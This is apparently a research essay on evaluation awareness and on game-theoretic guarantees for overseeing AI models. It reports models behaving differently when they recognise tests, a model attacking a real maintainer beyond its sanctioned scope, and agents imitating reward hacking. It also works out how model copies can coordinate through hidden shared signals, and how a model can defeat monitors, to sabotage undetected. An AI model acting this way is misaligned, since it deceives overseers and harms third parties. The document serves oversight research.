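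### What models write about tests

Which row of the table fits current models is an empirical question, and much of the evidence comes from the models' written reasoning. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI study *metagaming*, their term for reasoning about grading and oversight that lies outside the task's scenario. They followed OpenAI's o3 through a stage of training that rewarded capability and contained no alignment tests. The model wrote that it might be in an alignment test in 2% of alignment-test runs at the start of that stage and 20.6% at the end. It never wrote this on capability tests, though broader metagaming rose there too.

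Longer reasoning does not explain the rise in metagaming, because metagaming also increased in tests where reasoning length hardly changed. Incentives seem to matter more. In one test, OpenAI told the model that a high score would block its deployment, and mentions of evaluation increased during training. They did not increase when the instructions said that a low score would block deployment.

Later alignment training reduced metagaming only from 62.1% to 58.3% in a test with an impossible coding task. In a test that tempts the model to falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the drops in the second test meant that the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or that it had stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight.

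The models also misjudged the oversight they faced. In some runs they speculated about hidden checks, and METR, an independent evaluator, found that GPT-5 sometimes recognised a test but named the wrong organisation as its author. A model can also recognise an alignment test but wrongly conclude that the test rewards obeying dangerous instructions. A worst-case analysis assumes the model knows its situation perfectly, so it is pessimistic on this point.

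In real use, OpenAI confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of a sample of internal conversations with its coding agent and about 0.03% of ChatGPT's replies in another sample. None of the confirmed cases showed awareness of the deployment setting. This is mildly reassuring, because clues that reveal real use are more dangerous than clues that reveal a test. If 20.6% of tests were recognisable and no real tasks were, 1,000 tests would provide as much evidence as about 794 unrecognisable ones, and the average damage would rise only from 3.7 to 4.6 sabotaged tasks. But a model that recognises real use may have no reason to write about it.

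### What models recognise without writing it

Written statements give only a lower bound on awareness. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites the UK AI Security Institute's comparison of two Claude models. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of tests, compared with 12.5% for the older Opus 4.5. Yet Opus 4.6 mentioned the test unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0%, so counting only unprompted mentions would suggest that awareness had fallen. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* gives higher recognition rates for the same comparison, 80% for Opus 4.6 and 72% for Opus 4.5.

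Asking a model whether it is being tested can prompt a recognition that was absent during the task, so researchers have looked inside the models. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) trained probes on six open models to separate test prompts from ordinary ones. For every model, the best probe ranked a random test prompt as more test-like than a random ordinary one over 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. However, at least 93.9% of each model's outputs showed no sign of awareness, and the correlation across prompts between the probe's score and the written signs stayed below 0.19.

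One reading is that the models usually recognise tests without saying so. Another is that the probes partly detect the style of benchmark questions, which a model could represent without concluding anything from it. Heidari and colleagues did show that the internal pattern is connected to what models write, because strengthening it artificially increased mentions of testing by between 0.2 and 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* found that the internal signal grows steadily with model size across 15 models.

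To judge such tools, researchers need to know when the model recognised a test. To get this information, Donnelly and colleagues trained an open model to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it believes it is in a test, and to leave all mention of testing out of its reasoning. They then checked whether existing tools, applied without knowledge of the sign, could predict from the model's activations when the sign would appear. They tried ten probes, 22 measures that translate activations into likely words, and a language model that answers questions about activations, but none was reliable.

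The model's behaviour also suggests that recognition depends heavily on the kind of test. When its instructions identified it as one of the models that use the sign, it marked 99.7% of multiple-choice questions from one standard benchmark, but only 5.0% of harmful requests in a common safety test. It also marked 14.8% of ordinary conversations. These figures come from one specially trained model, and its training may have distorted what it recognises. Still, a single "awareness rate" for a whole set of tests could easily hide differences this large.

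### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model may recognise a test without changing its behaviour. Researchers can check whether this awareness affects behaviour by *steering*, which means adding a pattern to the model's activations to strengthen or weaken the awareness. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) recounts that Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that weakening the awareness made misaligned actions more likely in some cases. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), weakening it barely changed an open model's score for self-preserving behaviour, while strengthening it lowered the score from 56.7% to 39.9%. These results are compatible, because the open model rarely mentioned tests even without steering and may have had little awareness to weaken.

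Other work finds a smaller effect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' statements about being in a test had little effect on their behaviour. It also cites evidence that the abilities to recognise a test, act on that recognition and control it vary independently.

An incident in July 2026 gave the UK AI Security Institute a direct reason to study this question. During one of the institute's cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. It had described the people it targeted as simulated.

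UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) gives the background to a replay of the incident, and *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes the replay in full. The researchers resumed the task from a summary of the model's earlier work, with a simulator in place of the internet. They added up to 16 statements to the summary indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. With about four of these statements, Mythos 5 said more than half the time, when asked separately, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three runs out of 25.

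If a mistaken belief had caused the attack, correcting the belief should have stopped it. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest instead that the model reasoned towards whatever conclusion let it finish the task. For example, it took signs that the maintainer used AI coding tools as evidence that the maintainer was an AI. The evaluation game assumes that a model acts on what it knows, but here the model's actions did not match its answers. That mismatch weakens predictions about Mythos 5 but not worst-case guarantees, which allow for any action.

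Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 attempted the final step of an attack in 60% of runs, its successor Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and the newer Opus 5.5 in none. But the newer Anthropic models also suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which raised that possibility in only 2% of runs, so the institute could not confidently credit the improvement to better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about the cause.

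The sceptical explanation, that awareness alone caused the drop, requires Mythos 5.1 to have recognised almost every run as a test. As a rough calculation, suppose it would still attack in 60% of the runs it did not recognise as tests, and never attacks in those it did. To reach an overall attack rate of 0.3%, it must have recognised 99.5% of the runs. If better alignment also contributed to the drop, the required recognition rate is much lower.

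Evidence that awareness changes behaviour is stronger for the newest Claude models. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a coding task, saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from one task and a few days' work, and peralice calls it tentative. But a tester who ran only the version with the added line would have underestimated Fable 5.2's rate of cheating without it by a factor of about five.

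The system card for Mythos 5.2 provides similar evidence. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards. cheema (2026) summarises the card's measurements in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. In 43% of audit transcripts, readings of the model's internal activity connected awareness of a test to a specific choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

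A cautious reader could discard the transcripts in which awareness of being tested shaped the model's choices. Suppose an audit of 1,000 transcripts found no sabotage, and 430 of them were affected in this way. The remaining 570 would support 95% confidence that the rate of sabotage is below about 0.5%, compared with 0.3% for all 1,000. This bound is only slightly weaker, but it assumes that the remaining transcripts are typical. If the scenarios that most tempt the model to sabotage are also the easiest to recognise as tests, this method discards the most important transcripts.

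### What testers can do

*Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations*, a 2026 survey from the machine-learning conference ICML, groups the remedies into making tests more like real use, limiting what models learn about evaluations in training, and suppressing models' awareness of being tested. It argues that policy can encourage and enable all three.

The most direct remedy is to make tests more realistic, which moves the game closer to the case where the model cannot distinguish a test from deployment. Current simulators have had mixed success. In the institute's simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 wrote more often that the online services it reached were real than that they were simulated. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated. A simulator that is realistic enough for one model may therefore fail for a more capable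 one.

Keeping information about tests out of training data is harder, since researchers publish so much of it, but it may still be worthwhile. Donnelly and colleagues cite evidence that knowing how evaluations work can make models score as safer, even when they never mention being evaluated.

Developers who suppress a model's awareness of being tested need to check that the suppression worked. A drop in written mentions of testing is poor evidence, especially if the developer has penalised them in training, because the model may only have stopped writing such thoughts down. Tools that examine the model's internals would give better evidence if they were reliable, but Donnelly and colleagues' results suggest they are not yet. Steering the model during a test is less risky than training it not to show signs of awareness, because steering leaves its weights unchanged.

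Testers can also refuse to draw a conclusion. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model so often said it was being tested. Misbehaviour in a test is easier to interpret. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating it as important evidence even if the model wrote that everything was simulated, since Mythos 5 gave the same justification when its target was real.

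## What changes when several copies of a model share information?

A company may run hundreds of copies of one model at the same time, and its safety case may depend on the copies not cooperating, for instance if one copy reviews another's code. Game theorists call a group of players with the same payoff a *team*, even if its members know different things. How well a team does against an opponent depends on what its members can share:

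- *Independent* members can agree on a plan, including the odds of each action, but each makes its own random draws.
- Members with a *shared signal* also see the same random draw, and can use it to coordinate.
- *Communicating* members can tell each other what they observe during play.

von Stengel and Koller studied the independent case in *Team-Maxmin Equilibria* (1997). If *k* members use mixed strategies *x*₁ to *x*ₖ and the opponent uses *y*, the team's best guaranteed result is

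max over *x*₁, …, *x*ₖ of [ min over *y* of *u*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₖ, *y*) ].

A *team-maxmin equilibrium* consists of the strategies that achieve this maximum and the opponent's best reply. In *Team-maxmin equilibrium*, Basilico, Celli and colleagues (2016) note that one always exists, that it is unique except in special cases, and that no other Nash equilibrium is better for the team. In *On the team-maxmin equilibria*, Iimura (2024) extends the existence result to a more general setting with infinitely many strategies.

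### Two copies and one reviewer

Suppose a harmful change to some software has two halves, and each of two copies must hide one half in file A or file B. The overseer reviews one file. The copies succeed if they choose the same file and the overseer reviews the other.

Suppose two copies act independently and choose file A with probabilities *x* and *y*. They succeed with probability *xy* if the overseer reviews B, and (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*) if it reviews A. The product of these two probabilities is *x*(1 − *x*) × *y*(1 − *y*), which is at most 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16, so the smaller of them is at most 1/4. An overseer who knows *x* and *y* can therefore limit the copies' chance of success to at most 1/4. The copies can guarantee a 1/4 chance by each tossing a fair coin, because both then choose the unreviewed file a quarter of the time.

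If the copies share a random bit that the overseer can't see, both can choose A when the bit is 0 and B when it is 1. Their choices always match, and the overseer reviews the wrong file half the time, so the copies succeed with probability 1/2. No plan does better, because an overseer who picks a file at random catches any matching pair half the time.

If the overseer also sees the bit, the copies' draws are independent once the bit is known. The first calculation then applies separately to each value of the bit, and the copies' chance of success returns to 1/4, which they get by ignoring the bit and tossing their own coins. If they keep following the bit because they don't know the overseer can see it, they never succeed. If the overseer reads the bit correctly only with probability *q*, copies that follow it succeed with probability 1 − *q*, which is better than tossing separate coins when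 *q* is below 3/4.

Communication during play can help the copies even more. *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games* (Celli and Gatti, 2017) adds a "spy" to a team, a member who only watches the opponent. In this example, the two copies would succeed every time if a third copy saw which file the overseer had picked and told them.

| What the copies share | Success they can secure if the overseer knows their plan | Lowest limit the overseer can guarantee if they know its plan |
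|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| A random bit hidden from the overseer | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| A random bit that the overseer also sees | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| News of which file the overseer is reviewing | 1 | 1 |

The two limits in the first row differ because the minimax theorem fails for independent teams. *Correlated strategies and team coordination* (Farina, 2021) shows this with an equivalent game about matching pennies. If the overseer reviews each file half the time, independent copies can both always choose A and succeed half the time. Holding their success rate to 1/4 requires knowing the odds that each copy chooses A. A guarantee of 1/4 therefore assumes that the copies share no hidden signal and that the overseer can predict those odds.

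Each copy chooses each file half the time whether it uses a private coin or a shared bit, so testing one copy alone can't distinguish the two cases. The difference appears only when the copies' choices are compared. Two independent copies using fair coins match in half of all runs, and would match ten times in a row with probability 1/1,024, whereas copies following a shared bit always match. Independence is therefore an assumption about what the copies observe, and the overseer has to study them together to check it.

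A shared signal is easy to get. Farina points out that team members can seed a random number generator with a common clock to pick the same plan without exchanging messages. The overseer can read the clock too, but this doesn't help unless it knows how the copies turn the time into a choice. Copies of one model also start with the same weights, so they may respond to the same prompt in the same way even without a shared signal.

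In this game, the overseer could create independence instead of assuming it. It could label the files "1" and "2", randomly choosing which file gets which label separately for each copy. If the copies can't tell the files apart in any other way, each is equally likely to pick either file, independently of the other, whatever they planned. They then succeed exactly a quarter of the time, even if they share a bit. This guarantee fails if the copies can recognise the files from their contents.

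### Larger teams

If *k* copies must all choose the same file, they succeed with probability 1/2ᵏ when each flips its own coin, but still with probability 1/2 when they share a hidden random bit. For ten copies, that is 1/1,024 against 1/2, a factor of 512. Basilico and colleagues prove that this is the largest factor possible for ten copies with two actions each. In general, if payoffs run from 0 to 1 and each of *k* members has *m* actions, a shared signal can multiply the result that the team secures by at most *m*^(*k* − 1). This limit is little comfort to an overseer, because ten separated copies whose best plan works once in a thousand attempts might succeed about half the time with a shared signal.

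A team whose members share a goal can still fall short of its team-maxmin result. Suppose four copies need to choose the same file, but two choose A and two choose B. They fail, and no copy can fix this by switching alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. Basilico and colleagues show that even two team members can get stuck with a payoff of 0 in some games where a better plan exists. A worst-case analysis has to assume that the copies avoid such equilibria, perhaps because they can all work out the same plan.

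Celli and Gatti prove that a team does at least as well with communication as with a shared signal, and at least as well with a shared signal as without one. In the random games they tested, however, the advantage of communicating was extremely small and far below the theoretical limit. These experimental results may not apply to oversight that requires two copies to agree before an action goes ahead, because that requirement makes coordination valuable.

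An overseer who assumes that the copies communicate fully gets a safer limit that is also easier to compute. A team that communicates freely and privately acts like a single player, so a computer can find its best strategy in time polynomial in the size of the game tree. The problem is much harder for teams whose members act independently. *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (2026) describes a shift in research towards teams that can coordinate their random choices beforehand.

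### The overseer's monitors are also a team

An overseer made up of several monitors faces the same problem. Schulman and Vazirani (2017), in *The Duality Gap for Two-Team Zero-Sum Games*, measure what a team loses when its members have to randomise separately. Suppose payoffs range from −1 to 1, and a team of *k* members with two actions each would get 0 with a hidden shared signal. Without the signal, the team loses at most 1 − 2^(1 − *k*). The two checkers who had to examine the same task reach this limit, since their guarantee fell from 0 to −1/2 when they couldn't share a coin toss. With ten such checkers, the guarantee would fall to −0.998.

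The proof contains a practical rule for monitors that can't coordinate. Suppose the best shared plan sends both monitors to task 1 with probability 0.1 and to task 2 with probability 0.9. If each monitor uses those odds independently, both check task 1 only 1% of the time. Schulman and Vazirani's rule moves each monitor's odds closer to even, here to about 0.22 and 0.78. Both monitors then check task 1 5% of the time and task 2 60% of the time, each at least half as often as under the shared plan.

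Monitors may also need to share what they see. Suppose the overseer blocks work only if both of the two monitors whose random-looking bits match on honest work and differ on sabotage vote to block it. If neither monitor can see the other's bit, the most they can stop without blocking honest work is half of all sabotage. They can do this if one votes to block when it sees a 1 and the other when it sees a 0. If one monitor can read the other's bit, they can stop all sabotage and still block no honest work, because that monitor can vote to block only when the bits differ while the other always votes to block.

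Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel (2022), in *Zero-Sum Games Involving Teams Against Teams*, prove that more information can't hurt a team in a zero-sum game. They extend the two-player ordering of information structures to teams. For one structure to count as less informative than another, each member's signal must be a garbling of that member's own signal in the other structure, since members can't pool what they see unless the rules let them. The noise in these garblings may be common to the whole team. The result assumes that each team has its own source of shared randomness, independent of the other team's. This assumption also ensures that an equilibrium exists under the paper's technical conditions.

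As with single players, the result applies to one side's information at a time and fails when the two sides' interests are not opposed. In one of Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel's examples, two teams each have an expected cost of 1/6 when nobody knows a particular number. When everyone knows it, each team has a cost of 2 in the only equilibrium without randomisation.

They also prove that the value is continuous in *total variation*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two information structures give to the same event. Suppose a designer assumes that the copies never learn which of two servers has a flaw, but in 1% of runs they learn it from a log. The two structures differ by at most 0.01, so the copies' chance of success under optimal play can rise by at most one percentage point. The theorem covers only signals about facts that neither side chose, so it does not give this limit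 for a channel that the copies open through their own actions.

### What real agents have done

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents in a July 2026 OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation had been in contact, although they were meant to be isolated from one another, and that together they reached milestones they could not have reached alone. A safety claim that assumed these agents were independent would have rested on a false assumption. One incident can't show how often isolation fails, but it shows that an overseer needs evidence that agents are isolated and can't rely on the intended design.

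Agents can also stop acting independently without planning to coordinate. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. One planted agent in each network cheated this way every time. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

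The neighbour comparison alone doesn't prove that agents copied each other, because conditions that lead one agent to cheat may affect its neighbours too. Vaid's controlled experiments make copying the likely explanation. In teams where every agent started with an empty record of others' work, only 2 of 159 agents cheated, even with 256 agents to a team. When the record contained one cheat and no labels of approval, 61 of 80 agents cheated.

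This is imitation rather than planned coordination. In another experiment, 53 of 84 agents cheated when the cheater sent a message recommending the approach, and 54 of 84 cheated without the message. If the agents had been looking for partners in a joint plan, the message should have had some effect.

Imitation can still produce the same correlation as a shared bit. In the two-file game, suppose the second copy repeats the first copy's choice. The two always match, and they succeed half the time if the first chooses at random. But imitators don't adjust to the overseer. If the first copy always chooses A, an overseer who notices this can stop every attempt, whereas a coordinating team would switch files.

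Whether agents imitate each other or coordinate also affects audits. If 2% of agents cheat, auditing ten random agents finds at least one cheater about 18% of the time. If imitation raises the share to 30%, as in Vaid's networks after three rounds without warnings, the same audit finds at least one about 97% of the time. Coordinating agents might instead cheat only where they expect no audit.

Imitation is a bigger problem when one copy is supposed to check another. If each of two agents independently cheats 2% of the time, both cheat in 0.04% of cases. If the second sees the first agent's work and copies a cheat 44% of the time, both cheat in 0.88% of cases, or 22 times as often. These figures are only illustrative, because the network experiments used a single model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and the results varied widely. None of the 3,055 agents given a second problem in the networks cheated.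 In a separate experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat marked as accepted.

An overseer has some control over what information passes between agents. Rejecting a cheat but leaving it visible may not stop cheating from spreading. In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheats and the reviewer's verdicts also cheated. Vaid did not test whether removing rejected cheats from the record would stop the spread.

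Limiting memory seemed to help more. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had first seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Shared information can also discourage cheating. When an unlabelled record contained one cheat, one warning from an honest agent cut the number of agents that cheated from 61 of 80 to 12, and a second warning cut it to 2. Cutting off all contact between agents would block these warnings as well as the examples of cheating.

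## How wrong can a guarantee be if its information assumptions are wrong?

A designer who is wrong about who knows what may compute the value of the wrong game and so state a guarantee that no strategy can achieve. The designer may also play a strategy suited to the wrong game, which can do far worse than the best strategy for the real one.

*Security Games with Information Leakage* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2015) gives an example that contains both. A defender has two guards for four sites, and an attacker picks one site. At sites 1 and 2, the defender gets 1 if the attacked site has a guard and −2 if it doesn't. At sites 3 and 4, the defender gets 2 if it has a guard and −1 if it doesn't. The attacker's payoff is the negative of the defender's. If the attacker sees nothing, the defender should guard sites 1 and 2 with probability 2/3 each and sites 3 and 4 with probability 1/3 each, which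 gives the defender an average of 0 whichever site is attacked. Now suppose the attacker can see whether site 1 has a guard.

| Defender's plan | No leak | Attacker sees site 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Guard sites 1 and 2 (probability 2/3) or sites 3 and 4 (1/3) | 0 | −4/3 |
| Same odds for each site, spread over all six pairs | 0 | −8/9 |
| Always guard site 1, plus site 2 (5/9), site 3 (2/9) or site 4 (2/9) | −1/3 | −1/3 |

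The leak lowers the best guarantee the defender can get by 1/3, to −1/3. Keeping the first plan lowers the guarantee by a further 1, because a guard at site 1 then reveals that sites 3 and 4 are unguarded. The first two plans guard every site equally often, so a designer who assumes there is no leak has no reason to prefer either.

### How much the value can change

Gensbittel and colleagues measure how large the first mistake can be. They define the *value-based distance* between two information structures as the largest change in a game's value that switching from one to the other can cause, across all zero-sum games with payoffs between −1 and 1. Like Pęski's ordering, this distance concerns information about a fact that neither side chose, such as which of two servers has a flaw.

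The distance is at most twice the total variation between the two structures. Suppose that, under both structures, the overseer plays its best strategy for the first and the model plays its best strategy for the second. The overseer then gets at least the first structure's value under the first structure, and at most the second structure's value under the second. The two values therefore differ by no more than the results of this pair of strategies under the two structures, and those results differ only because the facts and signals have different probabilities.

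Suppose the flaw is equally likely to be in either server and the overseer knows which. The designer assumes that the model knows nothing, but in 10% of runs a log tells it. The total variation is 0.1, so the value can fall by at most 0.2. Gensbittel and colleagues also prove an exact formula for the largest possible fall:

max over games of [value(assumed) − value(actual)] = min over garblings of ‖actual with the overseer's signal garbled − assumed with the model's signal garbled‖.

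The double bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences in probability, which is twice the total variation. In the example, the best garbling gives the model in the assumed structure a random server name 10% of the time, which doesn't help the model because the name contains no information. The two structures then differ only when the random name is wrong, which happens in 5% of runs, so the largest fall is 0.1. The fall reaches this limit in a game where the model guesses the server, winning 1 if right and losing 1 if wrong.

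For structures with finitely many signals, finding the best garblings is a convex optimisation problem, which computers solve well. The distances also obey the triangle inequality, so if three doubtful assumptions introduce errors of at most 0.02, 0.03 and 0.05, the total error is at most 0.10.

The distance also has an upper limit that depends on how uncertain the fact is. If the most likely version of the fact has probability *p* under both structures, the distance is at most 2(1 − *p*). This limit is 1 when the flaw is equally likely to be in either of two servers, but only 0.1 when everyone knows there is a 95% chance that it is in the first.

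The importance of one signal can depend on the others. If a backup monitor's signal is independent of all the other signals once the truth is known, adding it can only reduce the maximum harm from losing the main monitor. Under a similar independence condition, giving the model extra information can only make the overseer's own signal more important.

### A leaked audit draw

In the three-task game, the overseer audits each task with probability 1/3 and can guarantee −1/3 if the draw stays hidden. Suppose the model sees the draw in advance with probability ε. When it does, it sabotages an unaudited task and the overseer gets −1. Otherwise the overseer still averages −1/3. The guarantee is therefore

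ε × (−1) + (1 − ε) × (−1/3) = −1/3 − 2ε/3,

which is −0.4 at ε = 0.1. Each percentage point of leakage costs about 0.007, and at ε = 1/4 the leak does as much damage as letting the model see past audits.

The figure is the same even if nothing marks a leak as genuine. Suppose the model always receives the name of a task, which is the true draw with probability ε and a random guess otherwise. The name is then right with probability ε + (1 − ε)/3. A hint that is right with probability *q* limits the overseer to −*q*, and substituting this probability for *q* gives the same figure.

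An overseer who doesn't know about the leak makes only the first mistake here. It overstates its guarantee but still uses the best strategy, because equal audit probabilities are best at every level of leakage.

### Near-certainty and common knowledge

No real overseer can establish that the rules of the game are common knowledge between it and a model. In zero-sum games, the lack of common knowledge hardly matters if both sides are nearly certain of the rules. Gensbittel and colleagues prove that if, with probability at least 1 − ε, each side is at least 1 − ε sure of the relevant fact, the value of the game is within 20ε of its value under common knowledge. For ε = 0.001, the margin is 0.02. The bound is too loose to help once ε reaches a few per cent.

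They apply this to Ariel Rubinstein's 1989 e-mail game. One player knows which of two situations holds. In one of them, a computer sends a message to the other player, whose computer confirms it, and confirmations go back and forth until one gets lost. If losses are rare, both players are nearly certain of the situation, but it never becomes common knowledge, because whoever sent the last message can't tell whether it arrived. This remaining doubt can prevent cooperation in a coordination game, but in a zero-sum game its effect disappears as losses become rarer. An earlier version of the work, *Value-Based Distance Between the Information Structures* (Gensbittel, Pęski and Renault, 2019), explains that players can benefit from common knowledge only if their interests are partly aligned.

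A small error in the information assumptions can matter much more when the players' interests are only partly opposed. Suppose the model learns about the flawed server from the log in 10.01% of runs instead of 10%. In zero-sum games, this changes the value by at most 0.0001. A 2020 version of the paper by Gensbittel and colleagues extends the distance to all two-player games by comparing their equilibrium payoffs. For structures like these, that distance is always 0 or 2, and here it is 2, the full range of payoffs. The proof builds a game in which one player's best move reveals exactly what it believes, and the smallest difference in beliefs decides a large payoff.

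Bergemann, Morris and Veiel (2024), in *A Strategic Topology on Information Structures*, found a more useful standard for general games by allowing players to choose actions that are only nearly optimal. Two information structures then lead to similar outcomes in every game if, with high probability, it is *approximate common knowledge* that the players' beliefs are close, meaning that everyone is nearly sure of it, everyone is nearly sure that everyone is nearly sure, and so on. No weaker standard works for all games. Unlike a zero-sum guarantee, a claim based on deterrence may therefore require evidence about what the model thinks the overseer believes.

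Gensbittel and colleagues prove that, if the required accuracy is fine enough, a designer cannot test a protocol against a finite list of information structures and treat every other structure as close to one on the list. They construct an infinite sequence of structures, each giving both sides one more signal than the last, in which any two structures differ by at least a fixed amount in some game. The amount they can prove is only 2 × 10⁻¹⁷, although they suspect the true figure is much larger, so the theorem leaves open whether a finite list is enough for a designer satisfied with an accuracy of 0.01. A finite list is enough if each side can receive only a limited number of different signals, because a fine enough grid of probabilities then covers every case.

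### Using the wrong strategy

An overseer who keeps using an old strategy can do badly even when the distance is small. The noisy monitor in the three-task game flags 40% of sabotaged tasks and 20% of honest ones. Suppose a software update swaps its outputs, so that it leaves those tasks unmarked and flags all the others. The signals carry the same information as before, so the value is still −0.093. But an overseer who doesn't know about the swap and keeps auditing flagged tasks gets −0.49.

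The 2019 version of the paper shows how an overseer with an optimal strategy for one information structure can adapt it to another. The overseer passes its new signal through the garbling from the distance formula, then applies the old strategy. The result is at most twice the distance below the new structure's value. For the swapped monitor, the garbling swaps the outputs back. This method only helps if the overseer knows what has changed. Otherwise, it must use twice the total variation as its margin, because the result of a fixed pair of strategies can't change by more than that.

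The swap is an accident, but a model can do similar damage on purpose. Suppose the model knows, for each task, whether the monitor would flag sabotage, perhaps because it can run a copy of the monitor on its work before submitting it. It can't predict false alarms on honest tasks. The overseer doesn't know about the leak and continues to audit a flagged task, or a random one if none is flagged.

- With probability 0.4³ = 0.064, the monitor would flag sabotage on any of the three tasks. The overseer would then catch it 81% of the time, so the model works honestly and the overseer gets 0.
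- With probability 0.936, sabotage would go unflagged on at least one task, and the model sabotages such a task. The overseer catches it only if neither honest task has a flag (0.64) and its random choice is right (1/3), which gives a probability of 0.213. Its average payoff is 2 × 0.213 − 1 = −0.573.

The overall average is 0.936 × (−0.573) = −0.537. This is worse than the −0.333 the overseer could guarantee without a monitor, because the flags now lead it away from the sabotage.

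An overseer who knows about the leak can guarantee −1/3 by ignoring the flags and auditing at random. It can't guarantee more, because the model can make the flags useless. By choosing which task to sabotage, the model can set the rate at which the monitor flags the sabotage anywhere between 6.4% and 78.4%. It sets this rate to 20%, the same as for honest work, while making each task equally likely to be the target. Any audit then finds the sabotage one time in three, whatever the flags show.

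| Overseer's rule | Model can't predict the flags | Model knows which sabotage the monitor would flag |
|---|---|---|
| Audit flagged tasks | −0.093 | −0.537 |
| Ignore the flags | −0.333 | −0.333 |

An overseer who promised −0.093 and got −0.537 fell short by 0.444. The leak accounts for 0.240 of this, and the unsuitable strategy for the other 0.204. If the overseer can only follow the flags or ignore them, following them is better on average as long as the probability of a leak is below about 54%. Ignoring them gives the better worst-case guarantee if the guarantee has to allow for a leak.

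### Erring on the safe side

In a zero-sum game, a designer who is unsure about information can get a valid lower bound on the overseer's payoff by assuming that the model knows more than it might and that the overseer knows less. The overseer can play its best strategy for this pessimistic game in the real game, because it has all the information the strategy needs and can add noise if necessary. The real model has no options that the better-informed model lacked, so the overseer gets at least the value of the pessimistic game.

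This avoids both mistakes, but only if the overseer also plays the pessimistic strategy. In the three-task game, the schedule that is best when the model can see past audits guarantees −1/2 even when it can't see them. An overseer who keeps equal probabilities isn't guaranteed −1/2, because it gets only −2/3 if the model can see past audits.

"Knowing less" must mean having less information in Blackwell's sense. If tests put a monitor's hit rate between 0.3 and 0.5 and its false-alarm rate between 0.1 and 0.2, the designer should assume a hit rate of 0.3 and a false-alarm rate of 0.2. With those rates, following the monitor's flags in the three-task game guarantees −0.213, provided the model can't predict the flags. If a shared log gives information to both the model and the overseer, the cautious assumption is that only the model can read it.

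The rule is not safe for predictions about a model with its own goals. In the card game from earlier, Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel note that two players who both see the card get 2 each. A first player who cautiously assumed that neither would see it would predict 3. Assuming a better-informed opponent can be just as misleading. In the one-task game, the overseer does better if the model has seen the audit rate, because seeing it deters the model.

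### When the model might know anything

One objection to cautious assumptions is that an all-knowing opponent makes every protocol look useless. In the three-task game, the overseer can get no more than −1 against a model that sees the schedule, the same as with no audit.

If the overseer draws the audit after the model has finished all three tasks, the guarantee of −1/3 holds even if the model can read every file, and whatever other information it has, because the draw hasn't happened yet while the model is working. The overseer must be able to hold back the tasks' results until after the audit, so this doesn't work if sabotage does its damage immediately.

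When the overseer can't rule out a leak by design, it can state a guarantee over a set of information structures, meaning the best result that a single strategy secures whichever structure in the set is real. For example, the overseer can guarantee −0.4 over all structures in which the model sees the draw with probability at most 10% and otherwise learns nothing about it. This guarantee is more useful than −1 and safer than −1/3, and critics can dispute the 10% bound.

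If interests are only partly opposed, the designer needs to know every outcome that could occur under some information the model might have. Bergemann and Morris (2013) showed in *Robust Predictions in Games with Incomplete Information* that these outcomes are exactly the *Bayes correlated equilibria* of the game. In such an equilibrium, the players act as if an adviser who knows all the facts had recommended an action to each of them privately, and no player can gain by deviating from the recommendation. The designer can therefore find the worst outcome by checking this condition, without listing information structures.

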